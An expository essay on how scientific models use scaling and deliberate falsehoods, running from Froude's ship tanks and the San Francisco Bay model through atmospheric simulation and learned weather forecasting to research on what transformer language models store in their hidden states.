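Scientists choose what their models leave out, whereas nobody chose which differences human eyes miss. Scientists also build in features they know to be false. People can still use such a model to answer questions correctly if they know how the false features affect the result.

### Ships in tanks

Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, describe a shipbuilder who has to fit a new engine to an ocean liner. She needs to know how strongly the water will resist the ship at its planned speed, so she tows a 1:100 model through a tank and measures the force. Multiplying that force by 100 would give the wrong answer, because many quantities aren't proportional to length. For example, a cube with sides 100 times as long has a million times the volume.

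The engineer William Froude found a better method in the nineteenth century. Part of a ship's resistance comes from making waves, and gravity governs these waves. A ship and its model make the same pattern of waves, at different sizes, if they have the same *Froude number*,

*V*/√(*gL*),

where *V* is speed, *L* is length and *g* is the strength of gravity. A model with 1/100 of the ship's length must therefore move at 1/10 of its speed. At these speeds, the resistance from waves is proportional to the amount of water displaced, so it is a million times greater for the ship.

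A model has *dynamic similarity* to its object if all the forces in it are in the same proportions as in the object. Friction with the water makes this impossible for the model ship. To get friction right as well, the model would need the ship's *Reynolds number*, which is speed times length divided by a measure of the fluid's stickiness. In the same water, a model 1/100 as long would have to go 100 times as fast as the ship, but it also has to go at 1/10 of the ship's speed.

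Froude therefore dealt with friction separately. He dragged planks covered in varnish, wax, tin foil and other surfaces through a tank in Torquay, and worked out a formula for friction from the results. Suppose the shipbuilder measures a total force of 1.4 newtons on her model, and the formula gives 1.1 newtons for friction. The other 0.3 newtons come from waves, and multiplying them by a million gives 300,000 newtons of wave resistance for the ship. If the formula gives 500,000 newtons for the ship's friction, the engine has to overcome 800,000. Multiplying the whole 1.4 newtons by a million would have given 1,400,000, which would call for a much larger engine than the ship needs.

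### The San Francisco Bay model

In 1957 the US Army Corps of Engineers finished a working model of San Francisco Bay in a warehouse in Sausalito. The Corps wanted to test a plan by John Reber to build two large dams in the bay and store fresh water behind them. The tests counted against the plan, and nobody built the dams.

The model is made of concrete slabs and covers about an acre and a half. According to the Northern California Geological Society's *Army Corps of Engineers San Francisco Bay Model*, one foot in the model stands for 1,000 feet horizontally but only 100 feet vertically. If the vertical scale were also 1:1000, a channel 10 metres deep would be one centimetre deep in the model. Half a metre of water over a tidal flat would be half a millimetre deep, shallow enough for surface tension to affect how it moved.

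The speed of a tide depends on the depth of the water, so the Froude number for the bay uses depth instead of length. Depths in the model are 1/100 of the real ones, so the other scales follow:

- Speeds are √(1/100) = 1/10 of the real ones.
- Times are distances divided by speeds, so they are (1/1000)/(1/10) = 1/100 of the real ones. A day takes 14.4 minutes.
- A river's flow is its width times its depth times its speed, so flows are 1/1000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or a millionth. A river that carries 1,000 cubic metres a second becomes a trickle of one litre a second.

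Stretching the depth makes friction too weak. The water's surface slopes ten times as steeply in the model as in the bay, so gravity pushes each kilogram of water along ten times as hard. The drag on each kilogram is proportional to the roughness of the bed times *V*²/*Z*, where *Z* is depth. Both *V*² and *Z* are 1/100 of their real values, so the drag would be the same as in the bay if the beds were equally rough. To keep friction in proportion to gravity, the model's bed must be ten times as rough by this measure.

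Electronic Design's *Real Big Simulations* describes how the engineers added the missing resistance by putting copper strips throughout the model. They adjusted the number of strips while calibrating the model. Together the strips slow the water by the right amount, though no single strip represents anything at the matching place in the bay.

Engineers used certain tides to tune the model's strips, so the model's success with those tides is no evidence that it is right. Reber's dams were hard to test fairly because they would have changed the currents, and there were no measurements of a dammed bay to compare with the model.

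Stretching the depth also limits what the model can be used to study. It works for tides, because their water moves mostly sideways, but not for short waves raised by wind, in which water moves up and down as much as along. Engineers who built a stretched model of the water around the Port of Anchorage in Alaska also had to consider eddies. Five of the nine terms that describe the forces from turbulence scale correctly in such a model, but the four that combine horizontal and vertical motion do not. The engineers judged that the overall pattern of currents would still be right, with errors mostly near the edges of the eddies.

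Pacific Standard's *The Fitness of Physical Models* mentions another distortion, unrelated to hydraulics, in which the builders turned the river delta by 45 degrees to fit it into the warehouse. A visitor who took compass bearings from the model would get the wrong directions for the delta.

### Frigg and Nguyen's four conditions

DEKI, Roman Frigg and James Nguyen's account of scientific representation, is named after its four conditions (denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation), and the Bay model meets all of them.

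- *Denotation*: the model stands for San Francisco Bay, and parts of it stand for parts of the bay.
- *Exemplification*: the model has certain features and also draws attention to them, as a paint sample does with its colour but not its weight. In a study of tides, these features are currents and water levels. The colour of the concrete is not one of them.
- *Keying-up*: a key converts these features into features of the bay. Here it multiplies speeds by 10, times by 100 and flows by a million.
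- *Imputation*: the engineers ascribe the result to the bay. If a current in the model moves at 5 centimetres a second, they conclude that the real one moves at 50. They may be mistaken, and the model would still represent the bay.

Frigg and Nguyen use "key" in a narrow sense, for a step that comes after an *interpretation* has turned an object into a model of some kind of thing. In the Phillips-Newlyn machine, the interpretation makes water stand for money. The key then specifies how the economy in the machine relates to a real one. Separating the two steps allows for models of things that don't exist, such as Maxwell's model of the ether, a substance physicists once thought filled space.

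The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Jared Millson and Mark Risjord, who argue that DEKI doesn't distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. An engineer who multiplied speeds by 7 would also have a key. Nguyen and Frigg say that a philosophical account can only show that a key is needed, and that scientists in each field have to find their own. That division of labour is reasonable, but it means that Froude's scaling, not DEKI, explains why the Bay model's results deserve trust.

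### Inference without a key

Mauricio Suárez proposes a less demanding, *inferential* account, on which a model represents something only if users direct it at that thing and the model allows competent, informed users to draw specific conclusions about it. He thinks there is nothing general to add about how users draw these conclusions. Gabriele Contessa objects that this leaves the inferences a mystery.

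Both accounts fit the Bay model, and both allow it to be wrong, but DEKI also distinguishes misreading a good model from building a bad one. An engineer who forgets to multiply the model's speeds by 10 has misread it. If she puts in too few copper strips, the model itself is bad, and reading it carefully won't fix the error. Suárez's account is compatible with this distinction but doesn't include it.

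Khalifa, Millson and Risjord propose a stronger version of inferentialism, in which a model represents something only if it yields scientifically justified answers to questions about it. An answer must be relevant, follow from the model and rest on suitable measurements. Users must also have interpreted the model's parts appropriately, and nothing else they know may undermine the inference. This excludes the engineer who multiplies by 7, but it seems to exclude too much. Nguyen and Frigg imagine a shipbuilder who doesn't know the ship's shape and tows an empty barrel instead. They call the barrel an inaccurate representation of the ship. If nothing she concludes from it is justified, it doesn't represent the ship at all under the stronger definition.

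### Why scientists use falsehoods

The Bay model's key corrects its distortions by multiplying. Other falsehoods need a different kind of correction. In another of Nguyen and Frigg's examples, a stunt planner wants to know how fast a car must go to jump across Tower Bridge when it is partly open. She treats the car as a sphere in a vacuum. If the bridge has length *l* and each half rises at an angle *α*, the gap is *l*(1 − cos *α*) wide, and the lowest safe speed is

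*v* = √(*gl*(1 − cos *α*)/sin 2*α*).

For a 60-metre bridge open at 30 degrees, the gap is 8 metres and the speed is 34 kilometres an hour.

Nguyen and Frigg suggest that the planner uses a *limit key* to account for the air resistance the real car will meet. She considers a series of models with less and less air resistance. If the car's path in these models gets ever closer to its path in the vacuum, and the real air resistance is small enough, then the real path must be close to the one she calculated. At this speed, air resistance on an ordinary car is about 40 newtons, compared with its weight of about 15,000 newtons, and shortens the jump by roughly a centimetre.

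The method can fail, because a small change in an assumption sometimes makes a large difference. In the eighteenth century, Jean d'Alembert proved that a fluid with no stickiness would exert no drag on a body moving steadily through it. Air has very little stickiness, but a cyclist feels plenty of drag. A model that sets the stickiness to zero would wrongly predict no drag, however small the real stickiness is.

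Philosophers disagree about what such falsehoods, or *idealisations*, are for. In 1985, Ernan McMullin described many of them as temporary simplifications that scientists remove when they can. For instance, the stunt planner could add air resistance to her equations.

Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that some idealisations should stay because they isolate what matters. One of his examples is Boyle's law, by which halving a gas's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Textbooks derive the law by assuming that the molecules never collide with each other, though in air each molecule collides billions of times a second. The derivation works because these collisions make no difference to the law. Strevens thinks that leaving them out shows that they are irrelevant, and that putting them back would make the explanation worse.

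Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that scientists also keep falsehoods about factors that do affect the outcome. The world is too complicated for people to grasp all at once, so scientists study one pattern of causes and misdescribe the others. Biologists who study natural selection often assume an infinite population, which removes the effects of chance, even though chance matters a great deal in small populations. Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that falsehoods like these can be part of our understanding, because they highlight features that the model shares with real things.

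Elgin's view depends on whether understanding comes from the falsehood itself or from a truth that users extract from it. With Boyle's law, it seems to come from the truth, since a student correctly learns that collisions don't affect the law. With the limit key, users likewise read "there is no air" as "the air makes little difference". These keys make the idealised models faithful for the questions their users ask. This supports Strevens in cases where users can tell which falsehoods are harmless. Potochnik's argument is stronger where they can't, or where they could not get an answer without a falsehood that affects it. Simulations of the atmosphere often depend on such falsehoods.

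### Waves on a grid

The equations of the atmosphere describe the wind at every point, but a computer can store it only at a limited number of points. Suppose the points are 100 kilometres apart. These are the heights of two waves at each point:

| Distance in km | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 120 km long | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
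| Wave 600 km long | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Between one point and the next, the shorter wave goes through five-sixths of a cycle. At the grid points, this looks the same as going back one-sixth of a cycle, as a 600-kilometre wave does. This is called *aliasing*. The American Institute of Physics' *Arakawa's Computation Device* compares it to the blotches that appear when someone looks through two overlapping window screens, although neither screen has blotches. To avoid aliasing, a wave must be at least two grid spacings long, which is 200 kilometres here.

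A simulation can start with only long waves and still run into this problem, because the wind carries itself along and the equations therefore multiply wind speeds together. Multiplying a 240-kilometre wave by itself gives

cos²(2π*x*/240) = ½ + ½ cos(2π*x*/120).

The result includes a 120-kilometre wave, which the grid represents as a 600-kilometre one, so energy that should have gone into a small eddy goes into a large wave that doesn't exist.

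### How Phillips's atmosphere broke down

In 1956 the meteorologist Norman Phillips published the first successful simulation of the atmosphere's general circulation. The model had two layers of air on a coarse grid, heated in the south and cooled in the north. Starting from air at rest, it developed a jet stream and moving weather systems much like real ones. But after some simulated weeks, the winds grew uncontrollably and the circulation pattern broke down.

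Phillips at first suspected ordinary calculation errors, but in 1959 he showed that aliasing could cause this kind of failure. Shorter time steps did not prevent it. According to the American Institute of Physics, each step magnified the false waves left by the previous one. Phillips found he could prevent the failure by regularly removing the shortest waves. This also removes some of the simulated weather's energy, and the loss adds up over a long simulation.

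Akio Arakawa, at the University of California, Los Angeles, published another solution in 1966. He let aliasing happen but stopped it from making the winds grow. He did this by rewriting the multiplication on the grid so that the total energy of motion stayed fixed, as did the total *enstrophy*, which measures how strongly the air is spinning.

A wave's enstrophy is proportional to its energy times the square of its *wave number*, the number of waves that fit across the region. Suppose a wave with wave number 2 has 8 units of energy, which gives an enstrophy of 8 × 4 = 32. If all 8 units moved to wave number 3, the enstrophy would be 72, which Arakawa's method prevents. Three units can move there only if the other five move to wave number 1, since 3 × 9 + 5 × 1 = 32. So energy can't accumulate in the shortest waves, and neither total energy nor total enstrophy can grow without limit.

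The philosopher Johannes Lenhard argued in 2007 that Arakawa made his simulation more stable but less realistic, because real air loses kinetic energy to friction. On Lenhard's view, the simulation succeeded by imitating the atmosphere's behaviour rather than by solving its equations more accurately. Eric Winsberg argues more broadly that simulations can be reliable because of assumptions nobody believes. His examples include artificial viscosity, which physicists add to simulations of explosions. A real shock wave is far thinner than the distance between grid points. Making the simulated fluid much too sticky spreads the shock over several points, so the simulation gets its speed right even though the shock is too thick.

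Real air doesn't conserve its energy of motion, as Lenhard says, but neither do most simulations that use Arakawa's method, because modellers add friction as a separate term. The equations that Arakawa put on the grid describe air without friction, and they conserve both energy and enstrophy exactly. An ordinary grid breaks this conservation and his method restores it, so in this respect his version is closer to the original equations. It still gets other things wrong, such as the movement of the smallest eddies. Like a mapmaker choosing between correct angles and correct areas, Arakawa had to choose which properties to keep, and he kept the ones that matter most for long simulations.

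### Weather models that learn from data

Since about 2022, neural networks have become serious rivals to weather simulations based on physical equations. They typically learn from ERA5, a record of past weather that uses a physics-based model to fill gaps in the observations. The network receives the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state at a later time, such as six hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a longer forecast.

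Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, tested such a network, GraphCast, against the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. The European Centre began running its own learned model, AIFS, as a regular service in February 2025. The US weather service followed in December 2025 with a system based on GraphCast. That system predicted the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately than the service's older model, but their strength less accurately.

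Weather-forecasting networks trained to minimise squared error often predict storms that are too weak. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring 10 millimetres of rain to town A or to town B, and none to the other. A forecast of 10 for A and 0 for B has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, or 100 on average. A forecast of 5 for both always has an error of 50. Training therefore favours the second forecast, although neither town will get 5 millimetres. Forecasts for later times are more blurred because the storm's position is less certain.

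Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, changed the training score so that it measured errors in the strength of features at each scale separately from errors in their position. After further training with this score, GraphCast could represent features down to about 160 kilometres, compared with 1,250 before. It also predicted the strength of tropical cyclones better.

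Another remedy is to produce many different forecasts. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, generates sharp forecasts from random starting noise, so some can put the storm over A and others over B. It beat the European Centre's set of physics-based forecasts on 97 per cent of 1,320 comparisons. The European Centre added a similar version of AIFS in July 2025, with training that rewards accuracy and a suitable amount of variation between forecasts.

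A forecast can also be accurate on each variable while the variables are physically inconsistent with each other. Away from the equator, the force from differences in pressure nearly balances the effect of the Earth's rotation, so large-scale winds blow almost parallel to lines of equal pressure. The small departures from this balance matter because they accompany rising air, clouds and rain. Bonavita (2024), in *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, found that several learned models reproduced these relations less realistically than the European Centre's physics-based model did. NeuralGCM, another Google system, avoids part of the problem by computing large-scale motion from physical equations and using a neural network only for processes too small for the grid.

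In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested how small errors grow in weather models. In physics-based simulations, tiny initial errors grow very fast, which limits how far ahead the weather can be forecast. The learned model Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this growth. But when the initial errors were about as large as those in real forecasts, it behaved much more like the physics-based model. So it could be faithful for tomorrow's forecast but not for studying how far ahead forecasting is possible.

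In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used the weather that followed to adjust GraphCast's starting conditions, and GraphCast then produced skilful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. Meteorologists usually put the limit at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim conclude that much longer forecasts are possible with accurate enough starting conditions. But some of the adjustments may have corrected GraphCast's own faults instead of errors in the starting data. The same conditions reduced errors in another model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for GraphCast at ten days. If GraphCast also fails to reproduce the fast growth of tiny errors in the real atmosphere, its long forecasts are weak evidence of how far ahead real weather can be predicted.

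Unusual weather also tests what these models have learned. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained a network on data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. The network then failed to predict category 5 storms, making them too weak. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the network could still predict them there, so it had carried over what it learned from other oceans. But it had not learned from weaker storms how strong a storm can get, which a simulation can calculate from the equations of motion.

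## How a network's format shapes what it stores

Arakawa chose which properties of air his grid would preserve. Neural networks also have a format that limits what they can store, but training determines how they use it. Most language models are *transformers*. A *tokeniser* cuts their input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token in the vocabulary has its own starting vector, called its *embedding*. The numbers in it are random at first and change during training. Each layer then takes two steps and adds the results of both to the vector it started with:

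1. One or more *attention heads* give every token a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1.
2. A *feed-forward* step transforms each token's vector separately.

The attention step looks as if it should lose information, because many different sets of numbers have the same average.

### Different prompts give different states

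Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformers almost never lose information in this way. If the weights start out random and training takes a finite number of ordinary steps, then with probability 1 any two prompts with different token sequences produce different hidden states at the last token. A mapping that never sends two inputs to the same output is called *injective*.

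The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the network's weights:

1. The network consists of smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials, so this function is *real-analytic*, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, *x*² − 3*x* + 2 is zero only at 1 and 2, and a random real number has probability 0 of being exactly 1 or 2.
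2. The function isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts. If the prompts first differ at an early token, for instance, an attention head can give nearly all its weight to that token.
3. Random starting weights therefore separate the prompts with probability 1.
4. A training step can stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten the region into a set with no volume. So training doesn't bring the prompts together either.
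5. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all of them at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any layer. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

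The theorem also led to a method for recovering a prompt from its hidden states. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the method tries different first tokens until one produces the first state, keeps that token, and repeats the process for each later position. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million tries, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. In a test on 100 such prompts, the method recovered all of them from GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the states at every position, and nobody has an efficient method that uses only the last state. A company that stores all these states is in effect storing its users' text, and Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules should treat the states as text.

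### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that two states differ but not by how much, and a small difference can be lost when a computer rounds numbers. Suppose an attention head averages evenly over a 0 followed by 999 ones, and then over the same list with one more 1. The averages are 0.999 and about 0.999001. In the 16-bit formats that many models use, neighboring numbers near 0.999 are at least 0.0004 apart, so a computer would store both averages as the same number. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the final states of prompts that differ only in a repeated last token get arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer.

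Rounding seems to make prompts collide mainly when they are unusual. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between the states of ordinary prompts grew with length at first and then levelled off. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions between ordinary prompts when hidden states are rounded to 8 bits. With more severe rounding, to 4 bits, it reports a modest number, mostly in deeper layers.

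Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity theorem shows only that the information is present in last-token states, so their conclusion that these states "faithfully encode the full input" is too strong. The theorem holds equally for an untrained network with random weights, which can't answer any question about the text. Even when a state identifies the whole prompt, a reader of limited power may be able to use almost none of that information. Injectivity is also one of the assumptions in Sutter and colleagues' proof that a flexible enough map can match a network to any algorithm that solves its task, so we can't use injectivity to determine which algorithm a network follows.

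The theorem also starts from tokens, so it doesn't cover anything the tokeniser dropped. If a tokeniser lowercases all letters, the network can't distinguish "Polish" from "polish". When the input is a measurement rather than text, the tokeniser can lose more.

### Planets in 7,000 bins

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Each bin is about 2 million kilometres wide, and the network can't distinguish positions that share a bin in both coordinates.

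The predictions were still excellent, with an *R*² above 0.9999. *R*² is the share of a quantity's variation that a prediction accounts for, so perfect predictions score 1 and always guessing the average scores 0.

By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like this. They *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further on a new task, to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions were poor. They then used a program to search for a formula that described the predictions. For one set of solar systems, the program found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. It found a different formula for each of five sets, and none was Newton's. When they gave a simpler model the true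 positions, velocities and masses, the same procedure found the right law.

The cosines in the fitted law mainly show that no simple law fits the network's answers, so they shouldn't be taken literally. Still, the network had learned to predict orbits without learning gravity in a form it could reuse. Similarly, a network trained on taxi routes in Manhattan can give valid routes without having a coherent street map.

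Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure partly to the bins. Each bin starts with its own random embedding, so at first the network treats two neighbouring bins as no more alike than two at opposite ends of the solar system. It has to learn their order from the data. In Vafa's trained network, Liu and colleagues found that the best weighted sum of each embedding's numbers recovered the bin's position with an *R*² of about 0.86. If all bins count equally, the typical error is 11 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is more than Saturn's distance. When positions are recovered this way, a circular orbit appears as four fuzzy clouds.

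In a simpler task, predicting points on a wave, the share of variation left unexplained was roughly

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *D*^−1.15 *V*^1.33,

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *V* the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins makes this share 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. Fewer bins therefore give the network a better map of space, but they also make its predictions coarser.

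An *R*² of 0.86 doesn't prove that the network lacks a good map, because the embeddings may hold positions in a way that a weighted sum misses. But a network that has to compute 1/*r*² needs distances, which are hard to get from a scrambled map. Ordinary language models have a milder version of this problem with numbers in text. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues recovered numbers from the models' embeddings with an *R*² of at least 0.95, but the embeddings also contained a lot of noise, and numbers with more decimal places were harder to recover.

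### Ellipses or forces

A network can avoid bins by taking coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then build up when it uses its own predictions as input, and in Liu and colleagues' first attempts planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins partly prevent this, because each prediction must come from a fixed list of positions. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct errors. With each network at its best settings, the one without bins then predicted better at every amount of data they tried.

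The network still didn't compute forces very precisely. With 100 past positions as input, its hidden states gave the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. It seemed to be fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, the *R*² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

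Two positions are enough for Newton's method. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun.

Liu and colleagues' problem was easier than Vafa's because the sun never moved and its gravity was always equally strong, so the force depended only on the planet's position. They also read the force from hidden states instead of fine-tuning the network to output it, so they didn't show that it would pass Vafa's test. They suggest that a network that computes forces would generalize better to situations unlike its training data, which is plausible but untested. For predicting ordinary orbits, the network with 100 positions was more accurate, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

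### Three features in two dimensions

A hidden state has a fixed number of dimensions, but a text has many features that might be worth storing, such as whether it is in French or mentions a dog. If every feature had a direction perpendicular to all the others, a network could store only as many features as it has dimensions. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than this by letting their directions overlap. Search engines that use one vector per document face a related limit on which sets of documents they can return.

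Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network stores a text's features by adding up the directions of those that are present. It reads a feature by scoring the hidden state against that feature's direction, as a search engine scores a document's vector against a query's. It then replaces negative scores with 0, an operation called *ReLU*.

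| Features present | Hidden state | Readings for A, B and C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, it adds −0.5 to the readings for B and C, but ReLU sets these negative readings to zero, so the result is exactly right. When A and B are both present, the network identifies the right features at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and leave the same state as when none are. Nothing that reads the state can tell these two cases apart, just as nobody can see the difference between two metamers.

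The arrangement is worthwhile only if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is usually absent. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two are present with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which gives a total squared error of 0.5, and all three with probability *p*³, which gives an error of 3. The average error is

0.5 × 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3*p*³ = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³.

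The alternative is to give A and B perpendicular directions and always guess the average for C, which gives an average error of *p*(1 − *p*). Superposition has less error if *p* is less than one third, and about 65 times less if each feature is present in 1 per cent of texts.

ReLU is essential here. In a smaller example, Shi and colleagues store two features in one dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. A readout that can only multiply and add reaches an *R*² of at most 0.5, however sparse the features are, while one with ReLU gets close to 1. Superposition therefore lets a network store information that a linear map would miss.

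These calculations assume that features occur independently, but real ones often don't. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to store which words appear in passages of internet text. In these networks, words that often appear together had directions that reinforced each other. If "Paris" and "France" are 60° apart, for example, each adds 0.5 to the other's reading, which helps when both words are present. The overlap then reflects which words appear together in the text, not only a shortage of dimensions.

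Most of this evidence comes from small networks whose features researchers chose. In a large language model, researchers first have to work out what the features are.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

For some artificial texts, researchers can calculate in advance what a good predictor should store. Suppose a machine repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. If she sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or the random digit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. So the next digit is random with probability 2/3 and a fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

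Her *belief state* is this list of three probabilities. Because they add up to 1, it corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty in one of the three possibilities. A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next digit. Before reading anything, she thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. After reading 0 and then 1, she still does, but she now also knows that the digit after next will be 0.

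Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. In the network's 64-dimensional final states, they found a plane on which different inputs formed nearly the same fractal. When they used only 20 per cent of the inputs to find the plane, the other 80 per cent also formed the fractal on it. The pattern disappeared when they paired inputs with the wrong belief states, so the method hadn't imposed the fractal on the data.

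Another process prints two random digits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next digit. The network represented these states differently, but Shai and colleagues recovered the full pattern only when they combined the activations of all the layers. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances with an *R*² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-digit predictions. The last layer can drop these distinctions because the model uses it only to predict the next digit.

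Vafa and colleagues found signs of the opposite in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often gave a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The two results are compatible because Shai and colleagues looked for distinctions anywhere in the hidden states, while Vafa and colleagues tested which distinctions a network relied on when it learned something new.

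### Adding where Bayes's rule multiplies

By Bayes's rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds, but an attention head can only add up contributions from separate tokens. Suppose a machine is in one of three equally likely states, A, B or C, and never changes state. It prints the letter *a* 60 per cent of the time in state A and 20 per cent in B or C. One *a* raises the probability of A from 1/3 to 0.6, a gain of 0.27. A second *a* should raise it to 0.82 and a third to 0.93. Adding 0.27 each time gives 0.87 and then 1.13, which can't be a probability.

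*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) used this limitation to predict what a one-layer transformer would store after its attention step, halfway through its computation. The formula starts with the probabilities before any evidence and adds a separate correction for each token. For Mess3, it gives a fractal that differs from the correct one. The transformer's states after the attention step closely matched the predicted fractal over a range of settings, and the feed-forward step then changed it to something close to the correct shape.

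Mess3's hidden stage changes over time, so older tokens give less evidence about the current stage. In one version, a token's evidence falls to 55 per cent of its previous value with each step. The weight the attention head gave a token fell at the same rate.

In other versions the stage usually changes at every step, so a sign of stage A now is evidence against A at the next step and for it at the one after. Representing this pattern requires weights that alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one attention head stored an incomplete version of the pattern and predicted worse. Networks with two heads didn't have this problem, since one head supplied the positive contributions and the other the negative ones.

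Belief states can also take up too many dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), each token combines the outputs of five separate processes with three dimensions each. A joint list of probabilities for all combinations has 3⁵ = 243 entries and varies in 242 dimensions. Five separate lists vary in only 10 dimensions in total, and lose nothing if the processes are independent. Although the network received only the combined tokens, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its states. The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, which made the separate lists lose information. The networks still began with about 10 dimensions and, when there was enough noise, added more later in training, so the format they used early on was simpler but less accurate.

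There is much less evidence of belief states in ordinary language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and similar shapes in large pretrained models. Only one group of features yielded evidence from both predictions and interventions that its shape represented beliefs.

### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a network that sees up to eight moves of a random walk and predicts the next one. The walker moves left, right, up or down on a square grid and must reach a fixed point after 20 steps. To predict the rest of the walk, the network needs only the walker's position and the number of steps taken.

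The first attention step computes almost exactly the average of the moves so far, because the head gives them nearly equal weight and opposite moves contribute opposite vectors. For right, right, up and left, the average is a quarter of a step to the right and a quarter of a step up. Each token's place in the sequence makes a separate contribution that records the time. Together, the average move in each direction and the logarithm of the time account for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the states after this step.

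The same four moves can occur in 12 orders, all with the same average. A network that meets the conditions of Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem would still give each order a different state, but the differences are small, and a good prediction doesn't depend on them.

The network also keeps information it doesn't need for the next step. In one version, obstacles allow the walker to move only up or down at three different places. The chances of each move are the same at all three, but the rest of the walk differs, and the network's states after attention still distinguish the places. The study suggests that the network keeps the walker's position because computing it with attention takes so little computation.

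Networks trained on different versions of the task had almost the same geometry after attention. The well-trained ones scored 0.95 to 0.97 with each other on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. The feed-forward step then adapted the states to each version's next moves, and for one pair of versions the score fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

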